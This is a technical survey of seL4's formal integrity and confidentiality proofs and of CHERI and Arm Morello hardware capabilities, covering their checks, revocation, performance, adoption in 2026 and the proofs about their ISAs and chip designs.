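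For a component *u*, write *s* ~ᵤ *t* if states *s* and *t* agree on everything that *u* is allowed to read. Let *d* be the component that is running, and write *d* ⇝ *u* if the policy allows information to flow from *d* to *u*. Suppose that *s* and *t* are at the same point in the schedule, and that one step takes *s* to *s′* and *t* to *t′*. Slightly simplified, the theorem is:

if *s* ~ᵤ *t*, and if (*d* ⇝ *u* implies *s* ~_d_ *t*), then *s′* ~ᵤ *t′*.

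In words, two runs that look the same to *u* will still look the same to it after the next step. The condition in brackets requires the two runs to look the same to the running component as well, but only if that component is allowed to send information to *u*.

Suppose *u* is the driver and the two runs differ only in the key. When the key store or the logger executes, the policy allows no flow from it to the driver, so the condition in brackets holds automatically and the driver's view stays the same across both runs. When the driver executes, it starts with the same view in both runs and so ends with the same view. Repeating this argument for each step covers runs of any length.

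If *u* is instead the logger, the theorem doesn't apply to two runs with different keys. They don't meet its condition, because the key store is allowed to send the logger information. The key store could write a key into its log page without violating any theorem, and only its own code can prevent that.

The example uses notifications because an ordinary endpoint would let information flow from the logger back to the driver. A program that sends a message through an endpoint has to wait until the receiver is ready, so the sender can learn something about the receiver from the wait. With the logger's help, the key store's secrets could then reach the driver.

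Refinement can break noninterference, as Klein and colleagues explain. Suppose a specification lets a system call return either 0 or 1. Nobody can learn a secret from that specification, but code that always returns the first bit of a secret key also refines it, because the specification allows both results. The developers therefore needed a form of noninterference that survives refinement, which meant removing choices from the specification if programs could observe how the kernel made them.

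Andronick, Klein and Murray (2012), in *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems*, reported a confidentiality proof for about 98% of the kernel. They couldn't extend it to scheduling and interrupt handling without changing how the kernel did both. After those changes, Toby Murray and colleagues completed the proof for all 8,830 lines of C in 2013, as they describe in *seL4*.

### How one shared page defeats the theorems

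Suppose an engineer wants a single chronological log. They replace the two log pages with one page that the driver and the key store can both read and write, and update the policy to match. The new policy is still well formed, since the conditions restrict Control, Grant and interrupts but not shared memory. The system fits the policy, and all the theorems still hold.

The attacker can now erase the key store's log entries, because the policy gives the driver Write authority over them. It may also be able to corrupt a key. Suppose the page begins with a number giving the position for the next entry, and the key store doesn't check it. The driver can change the number to a huge value that makes the key store write its next entry over one of its own keys. Integrity allows this because the key store itself changes the key, and a component may change anything of its own.

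The confidentiality theorem doesn't protect the keys from the driver either. The policy now allows information to flow from the key store to the driver, so the theorem covers only pairs of runs that look the same to the key store, which excludes runs with different keys. If the key store writes part of a key in a debugging message, the driver can read it. Under the old policy, the same mistake would have exposed the key only to the logger.

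A tool could detect a new arrow in the graph from the driver to a page that the key store uses, but it couldn't determine that the arrow was unintended. In her talk *V ⋁ ¬V?*, Andronick warns that building on a verified version of seL4 doesn't by itself give a system isolation. The system also needs the right policy, a correct initial setup, and trusted components that do what they should.

### Conditions for confidentiality

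seL4's ordinary scheduler leaks information. A high-priority thread can signal a low-priority one simply by using up its time or giving it away, because the second thread can tell the difference. To complete the confidentiality proof, the developers added domains. A domain is a group of threads that gets fixed periods of processor time in a fixed order. If the key store's domain has nothing to do, the processor sits idle until its period ends, since running the driver early would reveal that the key store was idle.

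The theorem therefore applies between domains and not between threads in the same domain. To use it, the people configuring the example have to meet several conditions:

- The driver, the key store and the logger each run in their own domain.
- The system runs on a single processor core.
- It doesn't use the MCS version of the kernel, for which nobody has yet proved the security theorems.
- No program uses the capability that authorizes changes to domains. The simplest way to ensure this is to delete it after startup.
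- The network card can't copy data to or from the key store's memory by direct memory access (DMA). None of the verified versions cover the hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, according to seL4's list of them. Integrity depends on this condition as well.

Even then, the driver may learn something by reading a clock. Gerwin Klein, who led the original proof, explained the theorem's limits on seL4's mailing list in reply to Tate-Gans (2022), a Google engineer. A thread can't observe whether a thread in another domain has given up its time, but the theorem covers only the order of events, not how long they take. It doesn't cover timing channels through caches or the small delays that occur when a kernel operation runs past the end of a period.

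### The fixed schedule and its replacement

Until 2026, developers wrote the domain schedule in a C file and compiled it into the kernel. Tate-Gans's *Thread Scheduling Domains* (2022) describes how the Google team set the number of domains to two, but the kernel ran only the first because nobody had replaced the default schedule file. Klein replied that domains might be the wrong tool because the schedule was "fully compile-time static".

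Klein, Kolanski and Zupancic (2025), in *Runtime Domain Schedules*, point out that nobody could distribute a verified kernel binary for others to use with their own schedules, because changing the schedule invalidated the verification. Each domain also had to keep the same periods for as long as the system ran, so an aircraft couldn't have one schedule for the ground and another for flight. The driver in the example might need a long period while it starts up and short, frequent ones afterward to respond quickly to the network, but a single schedule had to serve for both.

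seL4 15.0.0, released on March 31, 2026, replaced the file with two new kernel calls. The kernel now keeps a list of entries, each with a domain and a duration, and special entries mark where one schedule ends and the next begins. The list has room for 100 entries by default. The first call fills in an entry. The second chooses where in the list to start, which switches the whole system to another schedule at once. A program needs the domain capability for either call.

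At startup, a program can load several schedules, start one, and delete the capability. The schedule is then fixed, as before, and the old confidentiality proof applies unchanged. The program can instead hand the capability to a trusted controller that switches schedules later. Proofcraft, which implemented and verified the new interface, presents this as a way for systems with information-flow protection to go through different phases.

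Klein and colleagues say the existing proof still holds as long as no program uses the capability to switch schedules. The proof therefore covers only the periods between switches. Every domain can detect a switch, so if its timing depended on a secret, the controller would reveal that secret to all of them. The controller's designers have to justify the switches separately.

### Starting in the right state

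All these theorems assume a starting state that fits the policy, and the first program to run has to create that state. When seL4 starts, it gives this program capabilities to all the remaining memory. The program must create every thread and page table, distribute thousands of capabilities correctly, and then stop. If it leaves a stray capability to the key store's memory in one of the driver's slots, the system doesn't fit its policy and the theorems don't apply.

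seL4's developers use a language called capDL to describe the state they want. A capDL description lists every object and the capabilities it holds. For the example, it would list the three components' threads, memory and notifications, and it would show the logger holding a read-only capability to each log page. A standard program, the initializer, reads the description and builds the system from it. The developers proved that the initializer leaves the system in a state that conforms to the description. A tool can then check the policy against the description before the device is even switched on, and the result holds for the running system.

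Since March 2026, a capDL description can also include the domain schedule, which by default starts once the initializer has finished, according to the seL4 Foundation's *capDL Version 0.5.0 Release* (2026). One file can now hold all the important parts of the configuration for confidentiality.

The initializer's proof still has to assume that the kernel's unverified startup code leaves the machine in a correct state. The proof also wouldn't prevent the problem with the shared log page, because the initializer would set up the page exactly as the engineer described it.

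### Which theorems hold where

The table shows the position in late 2026. Authority confinement comes with integrity, as does availability of memory.

| Version of the kernel | Integrity | Confidentiality | System initialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes, since 2011 | Yes, since 2013 | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, able to host other operating systems | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, able to host other operating systems | Yes, since 2025 | Yes, since August 2026 | Started |
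| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes, since 2021 | No |
| 64-bit Intel | No | No | No |
| MCS, on any processor | No | No | No |

On August 21, 2026, Proofcraft announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre funded. The 64-bit Arm version is the first version of seL4 to have both a confidentiality proof and the ability to host other operating systems. This matters because designers often want to run a whole Linux system as an untrusted component to support their existing software. A designer who wants every theorem in the table still has to choose 32-bit Arm, and none of the theorems has been proved for Intel processors.

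The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the multicore proofs for completion in the third quarter of 2028. These proofs cover a configuration that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

Each "yes" also applies only to the code the proofs cover. Later in 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, seL4 17.0.0 fixed security problems in unverified versions and in the unproved parts of verified ones. The developers and outsiders, including the AI company Anthropic, had found these problems. The foundation advised users to upgrade.

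## How CHERI and Arm Morello enforce capabilities in hardware

seL4 can confine a network driver that an attacker has taken over, but it can't prevent the takeover. Programmers write most drivers, kernels and browsers in C or C++, and on today's processors a pointer in those languages is just a number. An attacker who finds a bug that changes the number can make the program read or write some other part of its address space. RISC-V International (2024), which is standardizing a version of CHERI for its open processor design, blames this weakness for most of the security vulnerabilities in today's software.

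Watson and colleagues, who develop CHERI, divide memory safety into three parts:

- Referential safety: nobody can corrupt a pointer and still use it, or make one up from ordinary data.
- Spatial safety: a pointer to one object can't reach another, such as the next one in memory.
- Temporal safety: a pointer to an object can't reach whatever later occupies the same memory.

Newer languages provide most of this, but switching to them would mean rewriting existing code, including more than 12 billion lines of open-source C and C++. Many existing defenses for C depend on random secrets, such as unpredictable memory addresses, and attackers have tended to get around each new defense within a couple of years. CHERI instead lets programmers keep their old code and recompile it so that every pointer becomes a CHERI capability.

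### What a capability contains

The address takes up 64 of a capability's 128 bits. The other 64 must hold a lower bound, an upper bound, the permissions and an object type, but one full-length bound would fill them. An early version of CHERI stored every field in full, which took 256 bits. Watson and colleagues rejected pointers four times the usual size because they would slow programs down too much.

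The current format compresses the bounds. A pointer is usually inside or near its object, so the bounds can share their upper bits with the address. The remaining bits work like scientific notation, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. This makes the bounds exact to the byte for small objects and coarser for large ones. The program's memory allocator therefore has to pad some large objects so that the bounds of one don't overlap the next.

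The permissions determine whether a program can use the capability to read data, write data or run code. Reading and writing other capabilities requires further permissions. Arm's tutorial *Sense and Capability* gives the example of a program that shares a buffer with one of its components but first removes the write permissions from the component's copy of the capability. The component then can't change the buffer through that copy.

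The object type is zero for an ordinary capability. Any other value means the capability is sealed, so nobody can use or alter it until it is unsealed.

The hardware keeps one validity tag for each register and one for each aligned 16-byte block of memory, which adds less than 1% to memory use. Programs can't address the tags or set them directly. Writing even one byte of ordinary data into a block clears its tag, while special instructions copy a capability together with its tag.

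When the machine starts, the hardware provides one or more capabilities that typically cover all of memory with every permission. All other capabilities descend from these. The kernel derives narrower ones for each program, and the program's allocator derives still narrower ones for each object. If an instruction would widen a capability's bounds or add a permission, the result has no tag. This property, called capability monotonicity, means that running code can keep or shrink the capabilities it can reach but never enlarge them.

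The hardware enforces the bounds that software sets, even if they are wrong. The kernel, allocator and compiler therefore remain in the trusted computing base for memory safety.

### What the processor checks

Every instruction that reads or writes memory names the capability it relies on. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, reproduces the part of Morello's definition that deals with such an access. The processor checks, in this order, that:

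1. the tag is set;
2. the capability isn't sealed;
3. its permissions include the requested kind of access;
4. every byte of the access is within its bounds.

If any check fails, the processor raises a fault, and the operating system normally stops the program. If all the checks pass, the access goes ahead only if the MMU's page tables also permit it.

The processor checks only the capability used for an access and never searches for another that would allow it. A program that holds many rights must therefore specify which one to use. This helps prevent confused deputies like the compiler that overwrote the billing file.

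Suppose a program asks for a 64-byte buffer, and the allocator returns a capability with base 0x1000 and top 0x1040. (These are hexadecimal numbers, in which 0x40 means 64.) An address A is within bounds if

0x1000 ≤ A < 0x1040,

so the last usable byte is at 0x103F. The byte at 0x1040 belongs to a different object, which records whether the user is an administrator.

Suppose a bug makes the program write 65 bytes into the buffer, one at a time. On an ordinary processor, the last write changes the administrator record. The MMU doesn't prevent this because it protects whole pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and both objects are on the same page. On a CHERI processor, the first 64 writes succeed and the 65th causes a fault, because its address, 0x1040, is not below the buffer's upper bound, which is also 0x1040. If the program instead wrote four bytes at once starting at 0x103E, the processor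 would reject the whole write because two of the bytes would fall outside the buffer.

Arm's tutorial shows the same thing with a program that reads the fourth element of a three-element array. Compiled for ordinary Arm processors, the program returns 42, the value of a neighboring variable meant to be secret. When the array's pointer is a capability, the program stops with an out-of-bounds fault.

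Next, suppose an attacker wants to read a key at 0x5000, starting from the program's capability for the buffer. They could try to:

- Overwrite the stored capability's address with 0x5000. This is an ordinary write, so it clears the tag, and the program faults when it next uses the pointer.
- Write all 16 bytes of a capability for the key, with every bit correct. This clears the tag too. The bits are right, but the processor won't accept them as a capability.
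- Move the capability to 0x5000 with an instruction designed for changing addresses. The bounds still run from 0x1000 to 0x1040, so any access fails. If the compressed format can't represent an address so far from the bounds, the tag is lost as well.
- Widen the bounds to include the key, which also produces a capability without a tag.

### What the checks miss

These checks don't stop a program from misusing memory it is allowed to access. Suppose a server stores each incoming message in the same 64-byte buffer. One user sends 64 bytes that include a password. The next user sends 10 bytes, claims to have sent 64, and asks for the message back. Without checking the length, the server returns 64 bytes, of which the last 54 come from the first user. The hardware allows every read because the tag is valid, the permission is right and the address is within bounds.

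Bounds also usually cover a whole object rather than its individual fields. If the administrator record were a field at the end of the same 64-byte object, a write that overran an earlier field could still change it. Compilers can set tighter bounds for each field, but that would break some C code that calculates an object's address from the address of one of its fields.

Even when the checks stop an attack, the program usually crashes. That is much better than a takeover, but an attacker who only wanted to shut down the service has succeeded.

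### Sealing and compartments

A program can still copy a sealed capability and pass it on. A library could give its users sealed capabilities for its internal records. Users can pass one back to identify a record, but only code with the authority to unseal capabilities of that object type can use it to access the record.

Sealing also protects jumps between pieces of code. A sealed capability can point to the start of a function, and the processor unseals it automatically when a program jumps to it. The caller can't move the pointer forward a few instructions to skip a password check, for example. Watson and colleagues decided to seal all the pointers that control where a program goes next, partly because of what they learned when Microsoft's security researchers attacked a browser's JavaScript engine running on CHERI.

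Programmers can use these tools to divide a program into compartments that share an address space but are each confined to their own capabilities. For example, a program can start a buggy image decoder with capabilities only for the decoder's own code, a stack, the compressed image (read-only) and an output buffer. The decoder may find more capabilities in the memory it can reach, but it can't create one for anything else.

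When the decoder finishes, it jumps to a sealed capability that the main program gave it. The processor unseals the capability and jumps to the main program's code in a single step, so the decoder can never use the unsealed version. Apart from exceptions, which transfer control to the kernel or another handler, such a jump is the only way for running code to gain access to capabilities it couldn't already reach.

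Watson and colleagues write that moving from memory safety to compartments changes the adversary from an "imperfect programmer" to a "malicious programmer". Monotonicity applies to any sequence of instructions, which a machine-checked proof confirms for Morello's ISA. A compartment can therefore contain an attacker who wrote all the code inside it. The main program still has to be careful about which capabilities it hands over and how it uses the decoder's output.

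CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI, can put each library a program uses in its own compartment. According to the Morello Project's *CHERI OS-feature matrix*, the current release includes this feature, while other kinds of compartment are still experimental. In *CAPIO* (2025), Ferraro and colleagues used compartments on Morello to separate networking code from the application that relies on it, so that a buffer overflow in the networking code can't corrupt the application.

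### Why use after free needs revocation

A capability's bounds and permissions do not expire when the program frees the memory, so on their own they do not prevent use-after-free bugs. Suppose the program frees its 64-byte buffer but keeps an old copy of the capability. The allocator then reuses the memory from 0x1000 to 0x1040 to store a key. The old capability still has a valid tag, and its bounds still cover that memory, so all four checks pass and the program can read the key.

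CHERI has no equivalent of the tree that seL4 uses for revocation, and copies of a capability may be in any register or anywhere in memory. CHERI's designers avoided central tables because processors would have to read them and sometimes wait.

CheriBSD therefore searches for the copies. When a program frees memory, the allocator quarantines it. Once enough has accumulated, the system sweeps through the program's memory and registers and clears the tag of every capability that points into the quarantine. The allocator reuses the memory only after this sweep. The search is reliable because the tags distinguish real capabilities from numbers that look like them. On Morello, the MMU catches attempts to load capabilities from pages that the sweep hasn't reached yet, so the program doesn't have to stop for the whole sweep.

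After a program frees a buffer, it can still read and write that memory through the old capability until the revocation sweep, but no new object is placed there before then. Revocation prevents the old capability from being used to access the next object allocated in that memory.

The quarantine ties up memory, and the sweeps take time. *PICASSO* (2026) measured an average slowdown of 11% from CheriBSD's method on a standard set of test programs. Its own method, which labels capabilities with "colors" and adds a lookup to the processor, reduced this to 5%. *CHERI-D* (2026) instead gives each object an identifier. Both projects tested their designs on FPGAs, reprogrammable chips that can imitate a new processor.

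Revocation also doesn't cover the stack, where functions keep their local variables, because functions allocate and free that memory too often for sweeps to keep up. Watson and colleagues say that use-after-free bugs on the stack are not very common in C but occur more often in C++, and that compilers have no obvious remedy. In the version of CheriBSD they described in 2024, revocation protected ordinary programs but not the kernel, so a use-after-free bug in the kernel, the most privileged code on the machine, could still be dangerous.

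### Morello, a research prototype

Arm announced Morello in 2019 as part of Digital Security by Design, a British program. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (2021) describes the program as a £187 million initiative and the processor as experimental. Arm added CHERI to the Neoverse N1, a fast 64-bit design that cloud companies such as Amazon use. The working chip had four cores running at up to 2.5 GHz, and its board could run a complete desktop system.

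Morello boards first shipped in January 2022. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) describes them as a "limited run" for industry partners to test. More than 70 companies, universities and government bodies later used Morello and its software, according to *Software ecosystem enablement*, a page by CTSRD-CHERI, the research project behind CHERI. Together they adapted over 100 million lines of open-source code.

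Arm designed Morello for experiments. For instance, the chip can store its tags in two ways so that researchers can compare them. Its designers had only a year for prototyping, and the CHERI parts did not get the years of tuning that had gone into the rest of the Neoverse N1.

Duettmann and colleagues' claim about recent Arm chips is wrong if it refers to chips in ordinary products. The standard Neoverse N1 is widely used but has no CHERI support. In 2024, two years after the Morello boards shipped, Watson and colleagues were still waiting for the first commercial CHERI products and expected them within 18 months.

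### How many vulnerabilities CHERI would have stopped

Microsoft's security team assessed on paper how CHERI would have affected each memory-safety vulnerability reported to it in 2019. *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020) reports that CHERI, combined with other defenses, would have reliably mitigated at least two thirds of them. The share of all vulnerabilities would be smaller, since many have nothing to do with memory. The team also wrote working exploits for CheriBSD and a browser engine, and concluded that CHERI was excellent on spatial safety but needed further measures for temporal safety and for code that confuses one type of data with another.

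A more recent test comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA for AI systems that find and fix vulnerabilities. The organizers had planted 14 memory-safety bugs in the web server nginx, which the CHERI team had separately adapted for CHERI. Neither group knew about the other's work. *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI* (Davis, 2026) reports that CHERI mitigated 13 of the bugs, and that the other was in code that doesn't run on FreeBSD. In ten of the 13 cases, CHERI detected the error and stopped the program, although one of these, a double free, only triggers a fault in newer versions of CheriBSD.

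The remaining three bugs were uses after free, which didn't cause an immediate fault. The researchers had to study the code around each one to show that quarantine prevented an attacker from exploiting it, and one of the three could still leak some information. Two of the ten bugs that CHERI caught probably weren't directly exploitable on an ordinary Arm processor. CHERI's developers judged the outcomes but hadn't chosen the bugs, so this is better evidence than a demonstration they had designed themselves. The exercise also revealed two more vulnerabilities that the contest's organizers had apparently added by accident.

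### How much code has to change

A three-month pilot project in 2021 adapted about six million lines of desktop software to CHERI by changing roughly 1,600 of them (0.026%). Most modern application code needed no changes. The usual problem was old code that stores a pointer in an ordinary integer, which is too small to hold a capability and has no tag. A sorting function can also lose the pointers' tags if it moves records containing pointers one piece at a time.

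Low-level software takes more work to adapt. Watson and colleagues report changes to 1.4% of the FreeBSD kernel, over 50 times the rate for the desktop software. For Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, Davis's figures imply about 12,000 changed lines in the 27 million lines of base code, but about 16,000 in the two million lines of V8, its JavaScript engine. After about 18 months of work by one person, the adapted browser was nearly usable.

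These percentages measure how much code people changed, and are weak evidence of how well it works afterward. CheriBSD offered about 10,000 adapted software packages in 2024, compared with 24,000 ordinary ones for the same machine. The developers used some of the adapted packages every day, but knew only that others compiled. Ordinary packages can run alongside the adapted ones, but without fine-grained protection. The processor checks all of an ordinary program's pointers against one default capability, which has to cover all the memory the program uses.

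### What it costs in speed

The best result for Morello is a 5.7% slowdown on some of the programs in SPECint 2006, an old but standard benchmark. The researchers measured this on FPGAs rather than the manufactured chip, using a design they had adjusted after the chip was made. They also changed how compiled programs call functions to avoid another weakness in the hardware.

They estimated that a mature design would be only 1.82% to 2.98% slower. To get this range, they ran programs with 128-bit pointers on the ordinary Neoverse N1 design, without using capabilities. The estimate therefore includes the slowdown from moving larger pointers but assumes that capability checks add none. That is plausible, since the processor can make the checks while it calculates the address, but nobody had built such a chip to confirm it. CHERI made Morello's cores and caches less than 6% larger.

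None of these figures includes revocation. PICASSO's 11% comes from a different processor, so it can't simply be added to them, but a program that needs temporal safety will incur both overheads.

How much CHERI slows a program also depends on what the program does. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) found a significant slowdown on Morello when a test program followed pointers through a small amount of data. The difference shrank for larger amounts, because the processor then has to fetch data from main memory 64 bytes at a time, which takes equally long for an 8-byte pointer and a 16-byte capability. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *TechReport*, argue that CHERI's effect on performance "remains understudied" because researchers have lacked a detailed enough simulator of a processor's internals, which they have now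 built.

### Adoption in 2026

RISC-V International is making CHERI one of RISC-V's base instruction sets, under the name RVY. The specification is marked stable, so changes are still possible but should be limited. The instructions for sealing a capability with a chosen object type and the support for running several operating systems on one machine are still experimental. According to LLVM's *Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026), the standard was still a draft in May, when the widely used compiler project began to support it.

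FreeBSD's developers plan to include CHERI in version 16 of the main system rather than keep it in a separate research version. They plan to add compartments in early 2027 and revocation for ordinary programs in mid-2027, later than the basic support because these changes are riskier. In June 2026, Davis said that 64-bit RISC-V chips with CHERI were "on the way" and that only FPGA versions were available in the meantime.

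CHERI is further along on small devices. CHERIoT is a version for 32-bit microcontrollers, the simple processors inside appliances and industrial equipment. Microsoft developed it, and several companies now contribute. Its capabilities take up 64 bits instead of 128. A microcontroller has so little memory that it can sweep all of it frequently, and extra hardware lets CHERIoT stop every use of freed heap memory, even before that memory is reallocated. The CHERIoT project published version 1.0 of the instruction set in November 2025 (CHERIoT, 2025).

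The British company SCI Semiconductor made the first CHERIoT chips, called ICENI. In 2024 it expected to ship chips late that year, but the first batch arrived in early 2026, according to a co-founder in CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026). The chips run at up to 250 MHz, a tenth of Morello's speed. By September the company had more than £2 million in orders and had raised £5 million to increase production, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026). In November, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the company as developing the ICENI range.

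Much of the demand so far comes from the British government. *Codasip Powers UK Digital Security by Design Innovation Contracts with CHERI Technology*, by Lindsay, describes a £5 million government contract for the chip company EnSilica to develop a secure processor using CHERI technology from Codasip, Lindsay's employer. In March 2026 the government and PA Consulting (2026) started a group to bring together chip suppliers, equipment makers and the operators of critical infrastructure. Chipmakers want to see customers before they invest, but those customers want to see chips first, and the group may help with this problem.

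AI could weaken the case for CHERI by making it easy to translate old C code into safer languages. Rebert (2026), in *Memory Safety at Scale*, a talk at a CHERI conference, considers a future in which AI progress levels off and mass rewriting remains impractical. In that future, CHERI is valuable because it protects old code that its users don't own and can't change. AI progress hasn't leveled off, so this argument may become less persuasive. The argument for compartments doesn't depend on it, because a component written in a safe language can still be malicious, so the system still has to limit what that component can access.

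## What has been proved about CHERI designs and chips

A compartment can contain a malicious component only if no sequence of instructions can enlarge the capabilities it received. Whether this is true of a real device depends on three separate claims:

- The ISA is secure. If every instruction does exactly what its definition requires, code can't gain access it shouldn't have.
- The chip implements the ISA, so its circuits do what the definition requires.
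- The software uses the ISA well, and doesn't give components more capabilities than its programmers intended.

Researchers have made progress on proofs about ISAs, chip designs and software, but for different CHERI designs. The ISA proofs cover Morello and CHERI-MIPS, an older academic design. The fullest proof about a chip design is for CHERIoT-Ibex, a small processor for embedded devices. The software proofs cover a few dozen instructions of the operating system that runs on CHERIoT-Ibex.

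### Defining monotonicity

Capability monotonicity is hard to state exactly. Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues report in *Rigorous engineering for hardware security* that CHERI's designers had strong intuitions about it, but that their written descriptions omitted crucial details and caused confusion in their own discussions. One difficulty is that a register can legitimately gain rights. A program may load a capability for a large region into a register that previously held one for a small region, which is harmless because the program could already obtain the larger capability. The property therefore has to cover everything a program could obtain, not just what it holds at one moment.

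For a state *s* of the machine, let Reach(*s*) be the smallest set that contains:

- every capability in an ordinary register, and those in privileged registers if the set includes a capability that permits their use;
- every capability in memory that some capability in the set permits the program to load;
- everything the program can make from capabilities in the set by narrowing bounds, removing permissions, sealing, or unsealing with a suitable capability that is also in the set.

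Write *s* → *s′* if some sequence of instructions can take the machine from *s* to *s′* without handing control to another security domain. A security domain here is a body of code with its own capabilities, such as a compartment or the kernel, and has nothing to do with seL4's scheduling domains. Reachable capability monotonicity is the property that

*s* → *s′* implies Reach(*s′*) ⊆ Reach(*s*).

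If the image decoder's stack memory contains a leftover capability for a secret key, that capability is in Reach(*s*) from the start, even if the decoder never loads it. No sequence of instructions can bring the key within reach if it was out of reach at the start.

The property stops applying when control passes to another domain, either through a fault, interrupt or system call, or through a jump to a sealed capability that the decoder cannot unseal. If the decoder could already reach the unsealed version, the jump doesn't count as a transfer and the property still holds.

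The mapping from a program's addresses to physical memory also has to stay fixed. Capabilities contain the program's addresses, so if the kernel maps an address to different physical memory, an unchanged capability gives access to different data.

### The CHERI-MIPS proof

CHERI's developers first worked with MIPS, an older processor design. The CHERI-MIPS definition is about 7,000 lines long and covers some 180 instructions. Nienhuis and colleagues argue that neither testing nor careful reading could have established its security. A reviewer can check whether programs can bypass an MMU by confirming that every memory access goes through address translation. CHERI's protection has no single place to check, and a mistake in how one instruction interacts with faults or with kernel mode could undo all of it. Every chip that correctly followed a flawed definition would have the same vulnerability.

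*Verified security properties for the capability-enhanced CHERI-MIPS architecture* (Nienhuis, 2021) describes each step of the processor using nine abstract actions, one for each kind of memory access, capability manipulation and transfer between domains. The thesis uses these actions to work out which capabilities malicious code can obtain and which memory it can overwrite before it hands over control. It then proves that, in a simple compartment, an untrusted component that starts without access to a region of memory or a system register leaves both unchanged. The proof also applies in kernel mode, so it can support dividing a kernel into compartments.

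This is similar to seL4's integrity theorem, but CHERI-MIPS has no equivalent of seL4's confidentiality theorem. The ISA deliberately leaves some results open to give chip designers some freedom. Nienhuis and colleagues point out that a malicious chip could use that freedom to reveal secrets and still conform to the ISA, just as code that returns a bit of a key can refine a specification that allows either 0 or 1.

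### The Morello proof

Morello's ISA is about ten times as large. Arm's definition has 62,000 lines and covers 409 instructions, address translation and support for running several operating systems, among other things. *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* describes how Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues translated it into Sail, a language for defining ISAs, and then into Isabelle/HOL, where it grew to 210,000 lines. A single instruction that loads a capability depends on 7,300 lines of Sail. Arm was still designing Morello and sent them a new version every week, so they had to keep updating the proof.

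To avoid reasoning about all this at once, they wrote down four rules about what one instruction may do:

1. If it writes a capability to a register, it must be able to derive that capability from those it has already read. The only exceptions are transfers to another domain.
2. If it writes a capability to memory, the same applies, without exceptions.
3. It can use privileged registers only if the running code has permission. The processor may still look up the address of a fault handler.
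4. Every read or write of memory needs a capability with the right bounds and permissions, apart from the processor's own reading of page tables.

The rules describe an instruction as a list of register and memory reads and writes, without specifying how it calculates the values. The researchers proved once, by induction on the number of instructions, that any ISA obeying the rules is monotonic. They then showed, one instruction at a time and largely automatically, that each of Morello's instructions obeys them.

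The first rule is stronger than monotonicity, and the difference matters for memory safety. If a program holds capabilities for two separate buffers, monotonicity alone would allow a faulty instruction to turn a pointer to one into a pointer to the other, because the program can reach both. The first rule forbids this unless the instruction has read a capability that covers the other buffer.

A tool generated about 37,000 lines of the proof, and people wrote another 17,500. Isabelle checked the generated lines as well, so nobody has to trust the tool. The main proof took 24 person-months, after 23 person-months of preparation.

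The hardest part was the compressed bounds. When a program narrows a capability, the processor may have to round the new bounds outward to fit the format. Suppose the processor rounds to multiples of 16 and the old capability starts at 1,000. If the program requests a lower bound of 1,003, rounding it down to 992 would give the program access to eight bytes that the old capability didn't cover.

The proof shows that this can't happen. The processor picks the finest rounding that can describe a region enclosing the requested one. The old capability also encloses the requested region, so its rounding must be at least as coarse. Its bounds must therefore be multiples of 16, so it can't start at 1,000 and must start at 992 or lower. Part of this argument relies on an automatic solver whose answers Isabelle did not recheck.

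### What the Morello proof found and what it leaves out

The work uncovered several security bugs in Arm's definition. An instruction for filling memory with zeros lacked capability checks, so a program could have erased memory it had no right to access. Jump instructions could alter a sealed capability, which would then have been available to the code that handles faults. The function for narrowing bounds could wrongly change their upper bits. The researchers found this last bug with an automatic solver before they began the full proof. Arm fixed all the bugs before finalizing the hardware, which was possible because the project ran alongside the design work.

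The theorem assumes that no external debugger is attached and that two experimental instructions for setting tags directly are disabled. It also treats the page tables as fixed, so users still have to trust the kernel code that manages them. It covers only a single core running instructions in sequence. Bauereiss and colleagues expect that adding cores would make little difference as long as a capability and its tag always appear in memory together, but they haven't proved it.

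The translation from Arm's language to Isabelle could also introduce errors, and Arm's language has no independent mathematical definition to check it against. The researchers instead generated an emulator from the Sail version and ran many tests from Arm's compliance suite on it. The emulator matched Arm's simulator on 98.1% of the tests. Most of the differences came from features that the definition doesn't fully describe, and none affected monotonicity.

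The proof covers the specification, not the Morello chip. The researchers call verifying that hardware "extremely challenging."

### Checking a processor against its ISA

The task is easier for a small processor. CHERIoT-Ibex, Microsoft's open-source processor for the CHERIoT instruction set, has no cache or branch prediction. It does have a pipeline, so it works on several instructions at once, each at a different stage. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) verified its register-transfer level (RTL) design, the code that describes the processor's circuits and from which engineers produce the chip.

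An earlier project had verified parts of another CHERI processor, CHERI-Flute, after translating the ISA definition by hand. Each instruction could fail in more than a dozen ways, and the researchers had time to verify only the cases in which it succeeded. For CHERIoT-Ibex, the team built a tool that translates the Sail definition into SystemVerilog, the language of the hardware design, producing a second circuit that computes the whole effect of an instruction in one step.

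The researchers connected this reference circuit to the processor. As each instruction enters the last pipeline stage, the circuit takes the processor's current registers and computes what should happen. A model checker, a program that searches for any way to violate a stated property, then compares this answer with what the processor does.

The model checker uses a form of induction to cover runs of any length. It assumes that the property has held for *k* consecutive clock cycles and tries to prove that it holds in the next one. It can start from any state, including states the processor could never reach, and these produce false alarms. The researchers examined the alarms and added invariants to exclude the unreachable states, much as seL4's developers needed invariants about the kernel's lists.

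They also showed that nothing changes the registers between one instruction and the next, and that the processor never gets stuck. Let *aₙ* be the state the ISA requires after *n* instructions, let *sₙ* be the processor's state at the matching moment, and let abs be the function that picks out the parts of the processor's state that software can see. If the two start in agreement, then for every *n*,

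abs(*sₙ*) = *aₙ*.

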